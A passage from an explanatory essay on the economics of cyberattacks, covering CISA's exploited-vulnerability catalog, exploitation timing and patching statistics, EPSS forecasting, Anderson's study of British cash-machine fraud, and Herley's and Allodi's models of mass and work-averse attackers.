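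Agencies have until 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive's release, to start meeting the new deadlines, according to VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited vulnerabilities. CISA was already setting short deadlines before then, such as the three days it gave agencies for the Drupal and GeoServer flaws it added to the catalog on 27 November, as 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* shows.

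### What share of flaws attackers ever use

The catalog had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026), and 1,814 in early December 2026, according to 0dayNews. Vectra AI's *CVE explained* reports more than 308,000 CVEs since 1999, including 48,185 from 2025. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* records roughly 101,000 more between January and 21 November 2026, bringing the total to about 410,000. On these figures, CISA has listed about 0.4 percent of all CVEs.

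Broader definitions give higher shares. The security company Root Evidence (2026) worked from about 4,920 publicly known exploited vulnerabilities, or about 1.5 percent of the CVEs published by then. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* compared 237,687 CVEs with records of daily exploitation activity from a worldwide network of contributors and found activity for about 6 percent. CISA's figure is much lower partly because the agency lists only flaws that have a clear remedy and evidence of exploitation it considers reliable. By any of these counts, at least nine in ten flaws have no known exploitation, as Allodi's objection to standard models of attackers would predict.

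The share of published flaws that are exploited is falling, but this may not mean that anyone is safer. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) reports 324 additions to the catalog from January to 27 November 2026, compared with 224 in the same months of 2025. The share fell because the number of published flaws more than doubled. A company has to deal with the exploited flaws in its products, and an extra 50,000 flaws that nobody exploits do not reduce that work. Exploitation can also start years after publication, so some of the 2026 flaws may yet be exploited.

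### How old the exploited flaws are

Most of the flaws CISA has recently added to its catalog are new. KBY Technologies found that 71 percent of the 2026 additions had a CVE number from 2026, and only 13 percent had one from 2023 or earlier, down from 22 percent a year before.

The flaws that attackers use day after day are much older. For its 2026 report, Verizon checked the 1,526 vulnerabilities in the KEV catalog in February for exploitation over the previous twelve months, and found it for 991. It classed nearly half of those as "persistent", with activity on an average of 96 percent of days. Eighty percent of the persistent group had a CVE from before 2024, so organizations had had about two years to patch them. Cyentia found that 38 percent of exploitation attempts targeted vulnerabilities published more than ten years earlier.

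This is what we would expect from attackers who minimize costs. Once someone has written an exploit and set up a program to try it on every address on the internet, another day of attacks costs almost nothing. For the same reason, attack activity is weak evidence of success. A program that breaks into one machine in a million may still be worth running, and some old attack programs are probably still running because nobody has turned them off.

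### When a flaw falls out of use

Verizon also examined whether attackers return to flaws they have stopped using. It analyzed roughly 1.4 million observations of about 1,000 vulnerabilities over six years. For each vulnerability on each day, Verizon recorded the time since the last known exploitation and whether another followed within 30 days.

The chance of renewed exploitation falls by about half after 30 days without activity, by half again at 90 days, and by half once more at around nine months. After about a year, it is no higher than for a vulnerability that nobody has ever exploited. Between one and nine months, the chance therefore roughly halves each time the quiet period triples, which corresponds to

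**p(t) ≈ p(30) × (t/30)^−0.63**

where t is the number of days since the last known exploitation. Verizon draws a practical conclusion. If a company has to choose between a listed flaw that has been quiet for months and an unlisted one that attackers used last week, it may do better to patch the unlisted one first.

Verizon suggests an economic explanation. Attackers have to develop exploits and maintain the systems that search for vulnerable machines, and they can do only so much of this at once. Verizon adds that AI tools could disrupt the pattern by automating the work.

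The same curve could appear even if attackers never abandoned an exploit. Suppose attackers exploit some flaws every day and others about once a year, at random, and these rates never change. A flaw that hasn't been exploited for two months is then almost certainly one of the yearly ones, which have about an 8 percent chance of exploitation in the next 30 days. The chance falls with time since last use because the flaws that go unused for long are mostly those that were never popular. The reason for the decline doesn't matter to a defender deciding what to patch, but this alternative explanation weakens the curve as evidence that attackers drop old exploits when they take up new ones.

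### How soon after publication attacks begin

VulnCheck keeps a longer list than CISA's and dates each entry by the earliest evidence of exploitation. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 884 vulnerabilities whose first known exploitation came in 2025, while CISA added 245 to its catalog that year. Attackers had used 28.96 percent of the 884 on or before the day their CVE was published, up from 23.6 percent in 2024. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 in the first half of 2026, and attackers had used 23.43 percent of those by the day of publication. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in that half-year.

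The median time from publication to exploitation fell even though the share of immediate attacks also fell. Both can happen because the median depends on the whole list, including flaws first exploited years after publication. It drops if fewer of those turn up or if many more new flaws become available. CVE publication rose by 45 percent from the previous half-year, but about 200 of the vulnerabilities published in the first half of 2026 were exploited within 31 days, almost the same as in earlier years. It is therefore hard to tell whether attackers now move faster on any given flaw.

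People often read the 28.96 percent as the share of zero-days, but it is only a proxy. Garrity compares the first known attack with the date of the CVE, not the date of the fix. He chose the CVE's date because it is roughly when defenders learn of a flaw. The proxy can go wrong in several ways:

- A vendor may release a patch weeks before anyone publishes a CVE. Attacks in those weeks exploit a flaw that customers could have fixed, but they count as early.
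- If the CVE comes out in the morning and attacks begin that afternoon, the flaw falls into the same category as a true zero-day. Garrity warns about this case himself.
- A CVE may appear before the patch does. Attacks in between look late although no customer could have prevented them by patching.
- The first attack that anyone noticed may not have been the first. If investigators had missed the December 2024 intrusions through the Ivanti flaw and seen only those in January, it would have looked like an n-day.

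The first two problems make zero-days look more common than they are, the others make them look rarer, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger. Reporting habits also affect the figures. Operating systems had the highest share of early exploitation among the main product types in 2025, probably because companies such as Microsoft and Apple often announce attacks in the same notice as the patch.

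Other datasets give different speeds. CISA once stated that attackers used half of all exploited vulnerabilities within two days of disclosure, whereas Cyentia found a median of 139 days from publication. Each figure depends heavily on which exploited flaws the researchers knew about, so tracking changes within a single dataset is more informative than comparing datasets.

### Counting flaws and counting victims

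Even a perfect count of zero-days would not show how often attackers use them to break in. In a hypothetical year, attackers exploit 100 flaws, 29 of them zero-days. One of the other 71 is a ten-year-old flaw in a cheap router, which could account for more break-ins than all 29 zero-days combined.

| Type of flaw | Flaws | Victims per flaw | Victims | Share of intrusions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
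| Zero-day | 29 | 5 | 145 | 3% |
| Recent n-day | 70 | 20 | 1,400 | 31% |
| Old router flaw | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 66% |

Zero-days make up 29 percent of the flaws and 3 percent of the intrusions. If a gang instead used one of the zero-days on 3,000 victims, and the router flaw affected only 20, zero-days would account for 69 percent of intrusions, even though the list of flaws would be the same.

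More generally, if a fraction f of exploited flaws are zero-days, and the average zero-day and the average n-day have m₀ and m₁ victims, the zero-days' share of intrusions is

**fm₀ / (fm₀ + (1 − f)m₁)**

With f at 28.96 percent, zero-days cause less than a tenth of intrusions if the average n-day has at least 3.7 times as many victims as the average zero-day. They cause more than half if the average zero-day has at least 2.5 times as many victims as the average n-day. Both are plausible. Spies may use a zero-day on only a handful of targets to avoid discovery, while the gang behind the Oracle attacks used one on more than 100.

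Victims seem to be spread very unevenly across vulnerabilities. Cyentia found that half of exploited vulnerabilities never showed activity in more than 1 in 5,000 organizations, and that fewer than 5 percent reached more than 1 in 10. A few flaws therefore account for a large part of the activity, and their age when attackers used them matters far more than the average age across the list.

### Whether organizations patch what is on the list

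The catalog protects organizations only if they fix the vulnerabilities it lists. Verizon's scans found that organizations had fully fixed 26 percent of the KEV vulnerabilities present on their systems in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier. They had made no progress on 16 percent and had patched only some of the affected machines for the rest. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

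The 26 percent figure understates how much patching gets done, because a flaw counts as fixed only when every affected machine is patched. If a flaw affects 200 machines and each has a 99 percent chance of being patched, the chance that all 200 are patched is only 13 percent. In a separate dataset that counts each affected machine, Verizon found that 35 percent of instances were still open after 28 days in 2025, and that about 9 percent seemed likely to stay open indefinitely. The stricter measure is still defensible, because an intruder may need only one unpatched machine.

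Organizations have more to patch, so their results don't simply reflect less effort. The median organization had 16 KEV vulnerabilities to fix in 2025, up from 11. In the larger dataset, the number of instances grew from 69 million in 2022 to 527 million in 2025, while the number of organizations stayed roughly the same. Each year, 60 to 70 percent of instances remained open after a week. Verizon suspects that this is close to a limit on how fast organizations can patch with current resources, which makes the new three-day deadlines look ambitious.

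None of this directly shows that patching listed flaws prevents breaches. A direct test would compare break-ins at organizations that patch these flaws quickly with break-ins at similar organizations that don't. Verizon's breach records are anonymous, so readers cannot match them with its patching data. Still, the steady attacks on old flaws suggest that patching would help on some machines.

The delay before CISA lists a flaw limits what patching can achieve. GCVE's *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs*, an online comparison of such lists, shows that the median CISA entry was added 246 days after its CVE was published, although a quarter were added within 8 days. The median includes the old flaws that CISA loaded when it started the catalog, so it exaggerates the usual delay. Organizations that wait for a listing may still wait too long. In Verizon's data, organizations fixed 12 percent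 of instances before CISA listed the flaw in 2025, down from 17 percent the year before.

Some exploited flaws are never added to CISA's catalog. Of the 495 vulnerabilities newly exploited in the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers exploit 61 on decoy machines running real vulnerable software. CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. Garrity describes two flaws in LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, that attackers used to get in, collect passwords and install cryptocurrency miners. Neither was in the KEV catalog. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in pointing out such gaps. CISA's list is also meant for federal agencies, which presumably have little use for warnings about obscure website plugins.

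### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

Defenders who don't want to wait for CISA to list a vulnerability can use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), run by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. EPSS gives each CVE a probability, with daily updates, that someone will exploit it within the next 30 days.

Researchers judge such forecasts by coverage and efficiency. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a patching strategy would have fixed. Efficiency is the share of fixed flaws that attackers exploited. If attackers exploit 500 of 10,000 flaws and a company patches 800, including 400 of the exploited ones, its coverage is 400/500, or 80 percent, and its efficiency is 400/800, or 50 percent. Patching all 10,000 would raise coverage to 100 percent but cut efficiency to 5 percent.

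Cyentia reports roughly the same results for the third version of EPSS when a company patches everything with a score of at least 0.1. Patching by EPSS score takes about one sixth of the effort of patching every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more, and covers the same share of exploited flaws. Patching every flaw with a CVSS score of 9 or more covers only 37 percent of exploited flaws, while the same effort guided by EPSS covers 93 percent.

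The KEV catalog can be scored in a similar way, though only crudely. If 991 of 1,526 entries showed activity within a year, its efficiency over that period is about 65 percent. Its coverage of newly exploited flaws in 2025 was at most 28 percent, since CISA added 245 flaws while VulnCheck found 884. The catalog is thus a fairly reliable but incomplete guide to what attackers use. It also differs from EPSS on many flaws, with 26 percent of its entries scoring below 0.1 on 26 September 2026, according to GCVE. Many of these low scores may be correct, because a flaw can stay in the catalog long after attackers stop using it.

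EPSS works as well as it does because attackers are predictable, which supports the economic account. That account also implies that if enough companies patched everything scored above 0.1, attackers would have a reason to move to flaws just below that threshold, and the forecasts would get worse until the model was updated. An attacker with a specific target has even more reason to look there, since the target may have left open a flaw that few other attackers use. EPSS scores only flaws with a CVE, so it gives no warning about one that only the attacker knows.

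### Flaws that are on nobody's list

A list of known exploited flaws cannot show how many unknown ones are in use, because its entries would look the same whether it held nearly every exploited flaw or a small fraction of them.

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) compared the types of flaw that CISA listed over about a year with those in published vulnerabilities generally. Cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a valid request, ranks third among dangerous weaknesses overall but isn't in the top ten for exploited flaws. Attackers may find it less useful, but MITRE suggests that monitoring may also miss it, because part of the attack happens outside the victim's network and the request looks legitimate when it arrives.

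Agreement between catalogs is weak evidence that they are complete. GCVE's comparison covers 3,135 exploited vulnerabilities, of which 2,387 appear in more than one catalog. That much overlap would suggest that few were missing if the catalogs had found them independently, but catalogs often copy one another, and 58 percent of the vulnerabilities rest only on second-hand reports. Even independent catalogs could miss the same vulnerabilities, because honeypots attract attackers who try every machine they can find, and rarely those who target a particular victim.

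The usual reply is that unknown flaws matter less than their number suggests, because listed ones cause most of the damage. Robert Hansen, chief technology officer at Root Evidence, argues that exploitation is "highly concentrated and measurable" and that organizations should prioritize what attackers use. The concentration in Cyentia's data and the persistence of old flaws in Verizon's support his argument, at least for mass attackers.

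The reply is weaker than it sounds, because a flaw that does enough visible damage will usually end up on a list. A later study that counts the victims of the Oracle zero-day under "listed vulnerabilities" will include attacks that the list could not have prevented. This may be common in ransomware. VulnCheck (2026) found that 56.4 percent of the vulnerabilities it tied to ransomware in 2025 were discovered because attackers were already using them as zero-days. That is again a share of vulnerabilities rather than victims, so most ransomware victims may still have been attacked through older flaws.

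The case for enumerated defence requires that most damage come from flaws that were already listed when the intruder arrived and that victims had had time to fix. Persistent attacks on flaws from before 2024 make this plausible for ordinary crime. Testing it would require breach records that give the flaw, the date of entry and the date of the patch for each victim. The public figures from Verizon, CISA and VulnCheck do not combine all three.

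## Cash-machine fraud and the economics of attacking at scale

Breach totals rarely record which attacks the victim had prepared for, so they usually can't show whether a defence failed because attackers found something new or because the defender had planned for the wrong attacks. Ross Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) compared the methods thieves had used to rob British cash machines with the attacks that designers had expected.

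### How thieves robbed cash machines

In 1992, hundreds of bank customers went to the High Court in London over "phantom withdrawals", debits for cash they said they had never taken out. They hired Anderson, then a Cambridge research student who had designed cryptographic equipment for financial firms, as an expert. He interviewed criminals and former bank employees, analyzed victims' statements and searched the literature. In *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (2015), he put the claim at £2 million, from 2,000 people against 13 banks.

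The result is a collection of cases assembled by an expert for one side of a lawsuit, without a count of the thefts each method caused. It is good evidence that certain methods worked, but weaker evidence about which was most common. British banks could hardly supply better figures, because they denied that their systems were ever at fault and kept no central record of complaints.

The banks relied on cryptography to protect customers' PINs. In the usual design, a computer encrypted the account number with a secret "PIN key" and converted the start of the result into four digits. In Anderson's example, the result begins A2CE, which becomes 0224. Adding an offset of 6565, digit by digit, gives 6789, the PIN the customer chose. Anyone with the PIN key could work out the PIN for any account, so the equipment industry put most of its effort into keeping such keys secret.

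Thieves mostly got by without the key.

| What the thieves did | What helped them |
| --- | --- |
| A bank clerk issued an extra card for a Hastings woman's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200 | Items shown on a cash-machine statement never appeared on the statements posted to her home |
| A maintenance engineer in Scotland fitted a machine with a handheld computer that recorded account numbers and PINs | The bank stonewalled customers who complained |
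| Two men in Winchester watched people type their PINs, picked up their discarded receipts and made copies of their cards | The bank printed full account numbers on receipts |
| People typed a 14-digit test code that made one model of machine pay out ten banknotes | A bank had printed the code in its branch manual |
| Criminals ran a market stall in High Wycombe with a fake payment terminal that recorded cards and PINs | British banks had not warned customers about fake terminals |

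One bank had kept thefts by staff low by requiring two people to handle unissued cards and PINs. It dropped the rule to save money, and losses rose tenfold. This is only one bank, but the rise fits the economic account, which predicts more theft when stealing becomes easier.

Anderson also described a long series of technical weaknesses in the banks' encryption. Only two of these had led to losses, and he thought both could equally be classed as mistakes in setting up the equipment. At one bank, programmers had never set proper master keys, so technicians could calculate customers' PINs on test equipment. Some technicians charged local criminals for the PINs of stolen cards.

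Good cryptography may partly explain why code-breaking was rare, but some of the cryptography was very weak. One network with more than forty member banks "scrambled" its data by adding a constant, and nobody objected for five years. A rich criminal could have afforded to break even the standard encryption. Researchers at a Canadian bank estimated that about £30,000 of specialist computer time would recover a key shared between banks, which would expose every PIN that a bank sent or received over the network. Anderson reported no thief who had done this, and the Winchester pair managed their thefts by standing in the queue and using blank cards.

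Anderson blamed the mistake partly on companies hiring former government cryptographers to design their systems. These designers assumed that criminals would have the skills of a signals intelligence agency and that bank staff would know how to use the equipment. They concentrated on "what could possibly happen rather than on what was likely to happen".

Cash-machine designers listed the clever attacks, which are the ones people usually worry a list will miss, but left out attacks that used discarded receipts. Defenders can make the same mistake whenever they draw up a list by imagining a brilliant opponent.

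Anderson proposed a different list, borrowed from the engineering of safety-critical systems, where a specification should cover every possible failure, including every substantially new accident that anyone has reported. The designer then explains how the system prevents each failure and tests whether ordinary staff can operate it. Such a list would have helped in Winchester. Several years earlier, a dismissed technician in New York had used the receipt trick to steal more than $80,000, and the theft was public knowledge. The British bank stopped printing full account numbers on receipts only in mid-1992, after Anderson repeated the fraud on television.

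### Why isn't everyone hacked?

Most customers of these banks never lost money to such thieves, even though a bank that printed account numbers on receipts did so for every customer. Anderson guessed that about one cash-machine transaction in 10,000 went wrong, including those that went wrong through the banks' own errors.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, describes the same puzzle on the internet. It cites a survey in which 90 percent of people reused passwords across accounts and a fifth had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. But it also cites estimates that fewer than 5 percent of users have an account hijacked in a year.

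The usual way of thinking about security makes this hard to explain. It pits one defender, traditionally called Alice, against one attacker who tries everything, so that Alice is only as safe as her weakest link. If Pr{e(k)} is the chance that attack k succeeds given the effort e that Alice has put into stopping it, the chance that at least one of Q attacks succeeds is

**1 − (1 − Pr{e(1)}) × (1 − Pr{e(2)}) × … × (1 − Pr{e(Q)})**

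A user who faces twenty independent attacks, each with a 10 percent chance of success, has an 88 percent chance of being harmed by at least one. Halving each chance still leaves a 64 percent chance of harm.

The formula is correct for someone who faces all twenty attacks, but not everyone does. Herley (2016) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that even if there were two million cybercriminals, two billion internet users would outnumber them a thousand to one. So although criminals can send everyone a message, they can't look for each person's weakest link.

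### The mass attacker's sum

Florêncio and Herley therefore model a crowd of attackers facing a crowd of users. An attacker picks one method and uses it on a large number of people without knowing who is vulnerable or who has money. Attacker j's expected profit from using attack k on N people is

**Uⱼ(k) = (1 − Pr{SP}) × Σᵢ Pr{eᵢ(k)}Gᵢ − Cⱼ(N, k)**

Here Pr{eᵢ(k)} is the chance that person i falls for the attack, Gᵢ is what the attacker gains if so, and Cⱼ(N, k) is the cost of attacking all N people. Pr{SP} is the chance that a service provider, such as a bank, stops the theft. The sum runs over everyone attacked, including those who lose nothing. The formula is close to the rule pV − c − dL with p and V averaged over a population. It has no dL term because Florêncio and Herley treat the risk of arrest as negligible for internet criminals.

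They apply the model to people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1 percent of customers do this, and a program can find the dog's name online for 1 percent of customers and the bank username for 1 percent. If these are independent, the attack opens one account in a million. If that account holds $100, the attacker gains $100 for every million customers attacked, or a hundredth of a cent per customer.

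Florêncio and Herley don't put a figure on the cost. If looking up each customer costs a tenth of a cent, attacking a million customers costs $1,000. If only one of them is vulnerable, with $100 in the account, the attacker loses $900. Anyone who already knew which customer was vulnerable could take the $100, but the other 999,999 protect the careless one by making the search cost ten times what the account holds.

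The result depends heavily on the assumption that using a dog's name as a password and posting about the dog are independent. People who do one may also tend to do the other, and a modest correlation can make an unprofitable attack profitable. If a program could find the dog's name for everyone who uses it as a password, the attack would open 100 accounts per million and make a profit of $9,000.

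Florêncio and Herley add that if 100 attackers try the same trick, they all break into the same accounts and have to share the money, which cuts the gain to $1 per million customers. *Small World*, a Microsoft paper on such collisions, finds that several attackers together always extract less than one would alone. But competition protects users less than this suggests, because if an attack is profitable for one criminal and unprofitable for a hundred, some will give up and the rest will keep robbing people. The dog's-name attack is safe to ignore only because it would lose money even without rivals.

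On this model, how common a weakness is matters at least as much as how severe it is. Florêncio and Herley note that the ten most popular passwords in one leaked collection opened about 2 percent of accounts. An attacker who tries those ten on a million accounts would get into about 20,000 without researching anyone. A weak but unusual password may be safer than a popular one, as long as few other people's passwords are weak in the same way.

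In this model, a bank can also defend itself without listing possible attacks. If it blocks 90 percent of fraudulent transfers, it cuts the return on every method of stealing passwords by 90 percent, including methods nobody has described. Florêncio and Herley think this may be a bank's best investment.

Herley has used similar reasoning to defend people who ignore security advice. In Microsoft's *A Fresh Perspective on Internet Security*, he asserts that almost all browser warnings about website certificates are false alarms, so users spend effort avoiding a mostly theoretical harm.

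This explains the low rate of harm but doesn't prove that costs are the reason, since outsiders can rarely measure C or G. The model would be hard to defend if criminals widely ignored a weakness that was common, cheap to test for and easy to turn into money.

### Why targeted attackers need rich victims

A mass attacker spends almost nothing on each extra target, whereas a targeted attacker has to research each victim. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) calls them Carl and Klara, respectively. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in about $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, the same money would pay for Klara to spend an hour on each of 386 people at the minimum wage, while Carl reaches about 900,000 times as many.

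To earn as much as Carl for the same outlay, Klara needs

**Yₙ/Yₛ ≥ (Nₛ/Nₙ) × (Vₛ/Vₙ)**

where N is the number of people attacked, Y is the share who become victims, V is the average taken from each victim, and the subscripts s and n stand for scalable (Carl) and non-scalable (Klara). Herley cites an experiment in which 16 percent of people fell for generic phishing and 72 percent for personalized messages, an improvement of 4.5 times. If that were Klara's only advantage in yield, each of her victims would have to be worth about 200,000 times as much as one of Carl's.

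That comparison probably makes Klara's position look worse than it is. The experiment measured how many people fell for a message, and far fewer people hand money to a spammer. Herley quotes a yield of 8 in 100 million for pharmaceutical spam, which would mean 28 sales from 350 million emails. Klara needs to average only $7.25 per person she attacks. If one attempt in a hundred pays, each success has to bring in $725, which is a lot to expect from a stranger's email account but very little from a business.

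An attacker who spends an hour on each target needs targets whose value is well above average and visible from outside. Herley argues that few people qualify, because wealth is so concentrated that fewer than 2 percent of Americans have more than the average. That figure looks too low, because under a Pareto distribution, a common model of wealth, about 15 percent of people would be above average if the top 1 percent held a third of the total. Either way, most people are poor targets for such an attack.

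Recognizing the good targets is difficult too. In his 2016 paper, Herley treats it as a problem of classification, like screening for a disease. Let d be the share of people worth attacking and T the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to profit. When d is small, the attacker needs a test for which

**(true positive rate) / (false positive rate) ≥ T/d**

If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 must succeed, the test used to choose targets needs a true-positive rate at least 500 times its false-positive rate. For mammograms, after decades of research, that ratio is about 14.5. An attacker can usually reach the required ratio by making the test stricter, but the test will then miss most of the people worth attacking. Herley had made the same point about email scams in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012).

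Herley argues that everyone has to guard against attacks that scale, but that most people can neglect attacks that need individual effort if good targets are rare, hard to recognize and hard to turn into money. One of his examples is spying on somebody's screen or keyboard from nearby, for which he guesses that perhaps one device in 100,000 would be worth the trouble. The Winchester thieves made this kind of attack profitable by standing in a queue where almost everybody was about to type a PIN that gave access to cash. A defender who uses Herley's rule therefore has to ask how common good targets are where an attacker would look, because the average over all keyboards can be badly misleading.

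### Companies are easier to size up

Florêncio and Herley wrote about ordinary internet users and explicitly excluded businesses, attackers with a grudge, and the persistent intrusions usually associated with states. Verizon's records, however, cover organizations.

Attackers can often look up a company's revenue and scan the internet for devices running unpatched software. In a hypothetical case, a gang pays $1,000 to scan a million addresses and finds 100 companies with an exploitable flaw. It spends $5,000 of labor on each, or $500,000 in total, and five of them pay ransoms of $200,000 each, leaving the gang a profit of $499,000. Without the scan, spending the same labor on every address would have cost $5 billion.

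The gang attacks at scale when it scans, and spends money on individual victims only afterwards. Herley describes the same mixture in email scams, which start with bulk messages and continue with hours of personal manipulation. Companies therefore get much less protection from other people's caution than the dog's owner does. If a scan can find one vulnerable firm among 10,000, that firm gains little from the other 9,999 having patched.

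### When a neglected weakness becomes worth exploiting

The rate of harm among careless users stays low only while attacking them is unprofitable. Herley concedes that if attacks cost nothing, the old model applies again and Alice "can neglect no defense", but he doubts that costs ever get that low. Even where stealing a password is cheap, getting money out of a bank account is hard, because banks can reverse most transfers. Thieves have to recruit "money mules", who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that can't be recalled, and each mule is useful only once or twice.

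Ransomware has since weakened that part of the argument, because the victim pays the attacker directly. Herley mentioned ransomware as a possible strategy that works best on people without good backups. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) reports that the average payout had passed $2 million by 2025.

Anderson's cases show how long a weakness can go unexploited. One large British bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without tying it to the account number. A thief could replace the account number on his own card with a victim's and withdraw the victim's money using his own PIN. Criminals took fifteen years to discover this. One of the Winchester thieves wrote the method down, and copies appear to have circulated in British prisons, so other thieves could use it without having to discover it themselves. In many countries, losses stayed low for a long time while organized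 criminals ignored cash machines, then rose dramatically once those criminals took an interest.

The change can be abrupt because the model has a threshold. If the dog's-name attack costs a tenth of a cent per customer, nobody tries it. Once the cost falls below a hundredth of a cent, trying it on every customer of the bank is profitable, and everyone whom the other customers had been protecting loses that protection at once. Differences in attackers' costs would make the change somewhat more gradual. Still, a defender who had dropped the weakness from a list because nobody was exploiting it would get little warning from past breach data.

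Language models could lower the cost of tailoring an attack to each victim. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) concluded that such attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable, but would soon become profitable as models got cheaper. *Ransomware 3.0* describes a prototype that used about $0.70 worth of a commercial model per attack. The $2,800 that bought Klara 386 hours of work would cover the model fees for 4,000 of these attacks, but not the work of collecting a ransom.

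## Two million attack records and the attacker who avoids work

Herley's mass attacker incurs a small cost for each extra victim. An attacker who exploits software flaws also has a large upfront cost to develop or buy an exploit, which then works on every machine that still has the flaw. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argue that this fixed cost explains why attackers reuse old exploits for so long. They tested the idea on attack records from more than a million computers.

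Allodi and colleagues were arguing against an assumption from cryptography. In 1983 Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao proposed that a protocol for secret messages should withstand "arbitrary behavior of the saboteur". That is sensible for a protocol, but security standards came to apply much the same idea to whole networks. These standards tell defenders to fix every severe flaw because somebody will eventually use it. Allodi and colleagues reply that attacks on web users exploited only about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities then on record.

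### When to replace an exploit

Allodi and Massacci, in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, published a simpler version in 2015. In it, an attacker's expected profit at time t from an exploit for vulnerability v is

**U(t, v) = n(t, v) × r − c(v)**

where n is the number of machines on which the exploit works at that time, r is what the attacker makes from each machine, and c is the cost of obtaining and delivering the exploit. As owners update their machines, n falls towards zero. The attacker switches to a new exploit once it promises more profit than the old one.

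Suppose a gang has an exploit that works on 100,000 machines, each worth $1 a year, and every year owners patch half of the machines that are still vulnerable. A new exploit would work on 60,000 other machines. The gang can run only one exploit at a time and looks one year ahead.

| Year | Profit from keeping the old exploit | Profit from switching, if the new one costs $40,000 | Profit from switching, if it costs $5,000 |
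| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $100,000 | $20,000 | $55,000 |
| 2 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $55,000 |
| 3 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $55,000 |
| 4 | $12,500 | $20,000 | $55,000 |

The gang waits until the fourth year to switch at $40,000, but only until the second at $5,000. A gang that looked further ahead would switch sooner, because the new exploit keeps earning money after its first year.

The 2021 model lets the attacker keep the old exploits running after adding a new one. If the attacker adds an exploit at time T, revenue at a later time t is

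**rN[θ₀e^(−λt) + (θ₁ − θ₀)e^(−λ(t − T))]**

Here N is the total number of target machines and r is again the revenue per machine, now per unit of time. The share of machines that the old exploits could reach at the start is θ₀, the share that old and new exploits can reach together is θ₁, and the rate at which owners patch is λ. The first term is the remaining revenue from the old exploits, and the second is the revenue from machines that only the new exploit can reach.

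Adding up that second term over all future time, and discounting later income at a rate δ, gives the total value of the new exploit. It is worth building immediately if

**rN(θ₁ − θ₀)/(λ + δ) > C**

where C is the cost of developing it. In the example, λ is about 0.69 a year. If δ is 0.31, the new exploit is worth $60,000, so a gang that could run both exploits would build it at once, even for $40,000. But if the new flaw were in the same software version as the old one, θ₁ would equal θ₀ and the exploit would be worth nothing, however severe the flaw.

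If the inequality fails, the attacker always gains a little by waiting longer, since waiting puts off a loss. To get a date for the next exploit, Allodi and colleagues add a rule that the attacker stops waiting once further delay gains no more than a single machine brings in. The date is then

**T\* = (1/δ) log[δC/r − δN(θ₁ − θ₀)/(λ + δ)]**

The published formula has C/r where the paper's profit equation gives δC/r, apparently by mistake. In both versions, the wait is longer when exploits cost more and shorter when a new exploit reaches more new machines.

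The formula is more useful for those directions than for actual dates. It omits the old exploit's falling income because the attacker keeps that income whether or not a new exploit exists. Allodi and colleagues also derive a minimum wait of roughly 100 to 400 days from discount rates of 1 to 20 percent. If those are yearly rates, as discount rates usually are, 1/δ is between about 5 and 100 years.

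The model leads to three main predictions about mass attackers. They will use only one exploit per software version, since a second would reach no new machines. They will prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, because these keep C low. And they will be slow to exploit new flaws while old exploits still work.

### What Symantec recorded

The data come from Symantec, a large antivirus company, whose customers could agree to share records of attacks on their computers. Symantec's software recognizes an attack by its signature, a pattern typical of that attack. The researchers matched the 1,573 signatures to the CVEs of the flaws under attack, and dropped 112 that fitted more than one flaw.

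The "two million attack signatures" in the paper's title are rows in a table. Each row describes a group of similar machines in one country that Symantec saw attacked twice, a given number of days apart, through the same flaw or two different ones. In one row, 52 machines in the United States faced an attack on a flaw from 2003 and, 70 days later, an attack on a flaw from 2009. The main regression uses 2,324,500 such rows. The records cover up to three years for each machine, and the 2015 study used those from July 2009 to July 2012.

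### One exploit per version

To test the first prediction, the researchers compared three kinds of repeat attack on the same program. The second attack could use the same flaw, a different flaw in a different version, or a different flaw in the same version. The model predicts that attackers will most often reuse the same flaw and least often switch to a different flaw in the same version.

Repeat attacks on the same flaw were the most common kind for every type of software. Browser plug-ins, such as Adobe's Flash, followed the whole predicted order. For office-type programs, the researchers found no repeat attacks on different flaws. For server software, the two kinds of attack on a different flaw were about equally common.

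Internet Explorer was the exception, with more attacks on different flaws in the same version than in different versions. A single pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7 caused this. The published exploit for one was almost a copy of the exploit for the other, with the code rearranged and the variables renamed. Without that pair, the order was as predicted. Allodi and colleagues argue that this supports the model, since a second exploit that takes almost no work can be worth having even if it adds few victims. That is fair, but it means the prediction of one exploit per version holds only while exploits take a lot of work.

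The way versions were recorded may also make the model look more accurate than it is. For each flaw, the researchers recorded the last version that contained it. If one flaw lasted until version 9 of a program and another until version 10, an attacker who used both against version 9 would be counted as attacking two different versions.

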